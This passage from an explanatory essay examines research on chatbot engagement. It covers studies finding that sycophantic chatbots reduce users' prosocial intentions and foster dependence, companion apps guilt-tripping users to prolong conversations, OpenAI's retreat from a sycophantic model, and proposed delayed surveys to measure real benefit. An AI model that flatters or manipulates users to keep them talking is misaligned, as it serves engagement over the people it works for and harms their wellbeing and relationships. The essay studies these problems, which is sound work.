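The randomised comparisons are more reassuring. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those who typed, but did not end up worse off. At the same daily use, they were less dependent on the chatbot, although this comparison is less reliable because the voice itself changed how long people talked. So a design can increase use without increasing harm, at least over four weeks and at a few minutes a day.

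On average, participants in the trial also became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Studying typical use also reveals little about the people at greatest risk. In the study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users. MIT Media Lab warns that effects on this group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

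### Experiments on flattery

A more direct way to test flattery is to assign it at random. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Some got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while others got one without the flattery. Flattery reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others and promoted dependence on the chatbot.

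The researchers also asked whether people would use the chatbot again, but intending to return after one conversation doesn't mean someone will. Someone who leaves feeling vindicated may feel differently after repeating the chatbot's arguments to the friend in question. On the other hand, the friend may stop calling, which would leave the person with more free evenings to use the chatbot. Researchers could find out which happens more often by giving participants access to the same chatbot for a few months and recording both their visits and the state of the friendship.

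Two other lines of research concern signals other than return visits. The companion apps that tried to make people feel guilty for saying goodbye were prolonging a conversation, and the recorded replies could not show whether users came back the next day. Sharma and colleagues studied reactions, and found that users gave more thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. Neither line of research shows how training on return visits would turn out, although both make it easier to see how a chatbot could please people or keep them talking without helping them.

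### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI's published position is closer to that of Kleinberg and colleagues than to simply pursuing engagement. In its August 2025 post, the company wrote that less time in the product is often a good sign. Its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy when HH came out, but the rule did not help because no test enforced it.

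After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Schechner and colleagues report that the company adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too much.

Competition, however, pushed OpenAI to increase use of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, chief executive Sam Altman made improving ChatGPT the priority and called for "better use of user signals".

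These goals don't strictly contradict the August post, since a company can gain daily users while each spends less time. But if the tenant stops visiting once she has her deposit back, she meets the August post's standard for success while counting against the memo's goals. A weekly or monthly target would create less incentive to make the chatbot draw her back the next day.

Courts may also consider this question. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and families have accused it of putting engagement before safety with GPT-4o.

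### Asking users later

The most direct remedy is to ask people some weeks later whether they are glad they spent the time. Many platforms already survey users right after a session, but an immediate answer, like a heart reaction, comes before people have acted on the advice.

Surveys produce far too few answers to train a chatbot on directly. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them instead to learn when behaviour is a reliable guide. If the changes that increase engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, a company can trust its logs more. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop using.

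A survey can estimate moreishness, $p$. Suppose users say they wanted two exchanges per visit, but the logs record five. In the model, the three unwanted exchanges equal $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ is 0.75. Real users will not remember their visits this precisely, but the gap between wanted and actual use could still show whether a new version is worse than the old one.

Developers shouldn't try to reduce that gap to zero, because a chatbot that nobody uses also leads to no regretted time. A warmer tone can also be worth a little wasted time. Suppose that it makes the tenant's chatbot harder to stop using but also more valuable to her, with $v = 3 + 2p$. The best version for her is then one that she sometimes uses slightly longer than she meant to, since her net benefit rises from 4 without the warmth to 5 at $p=0.5$, then falls back to 4 at $p=0.75$.

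A company can feasibly include a delayed survey in an A/B test. If 70% of users of the old version are glad they spent time on it, detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,700 answers per group by the usual sample-size rule. If one person in ten replies, the company would have to invite 37,000 users of each version. It should draw them from everyone it assigned to that version, including people who have since left, because a survey inside the app would reach only those who came back. Low response rates could still bias the result if, for example, enthusiasts of one version were more likely to reply.

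Gladness can also mislead as a measure, since a person can remain grateful for flattery. Flattery is less likely to distort answers to questions about events. A company could ask the tenant whether she got her deposit back, whether she had to correct anything in the letter, and whether she has talked to anyone else about the dispute. Her answers would still depend partly on her landlord, but random assignment would spread difficult landlords evenly between the versions.

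Companies can gather evidence without a survey by reminding users to take a break. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a break returns control to the considered self. If only two of the five exchanges in each of the tenant's visits are useful, a well-timed reminder could spare her the other three. A company could show reminders to a random half of users and compare how soon the two halves stop. If people regularly leave as soon as they see a reminder, impulse was probably keeping them there. If they also come back as often as before, the company has lost only time that they didn't want to spend.
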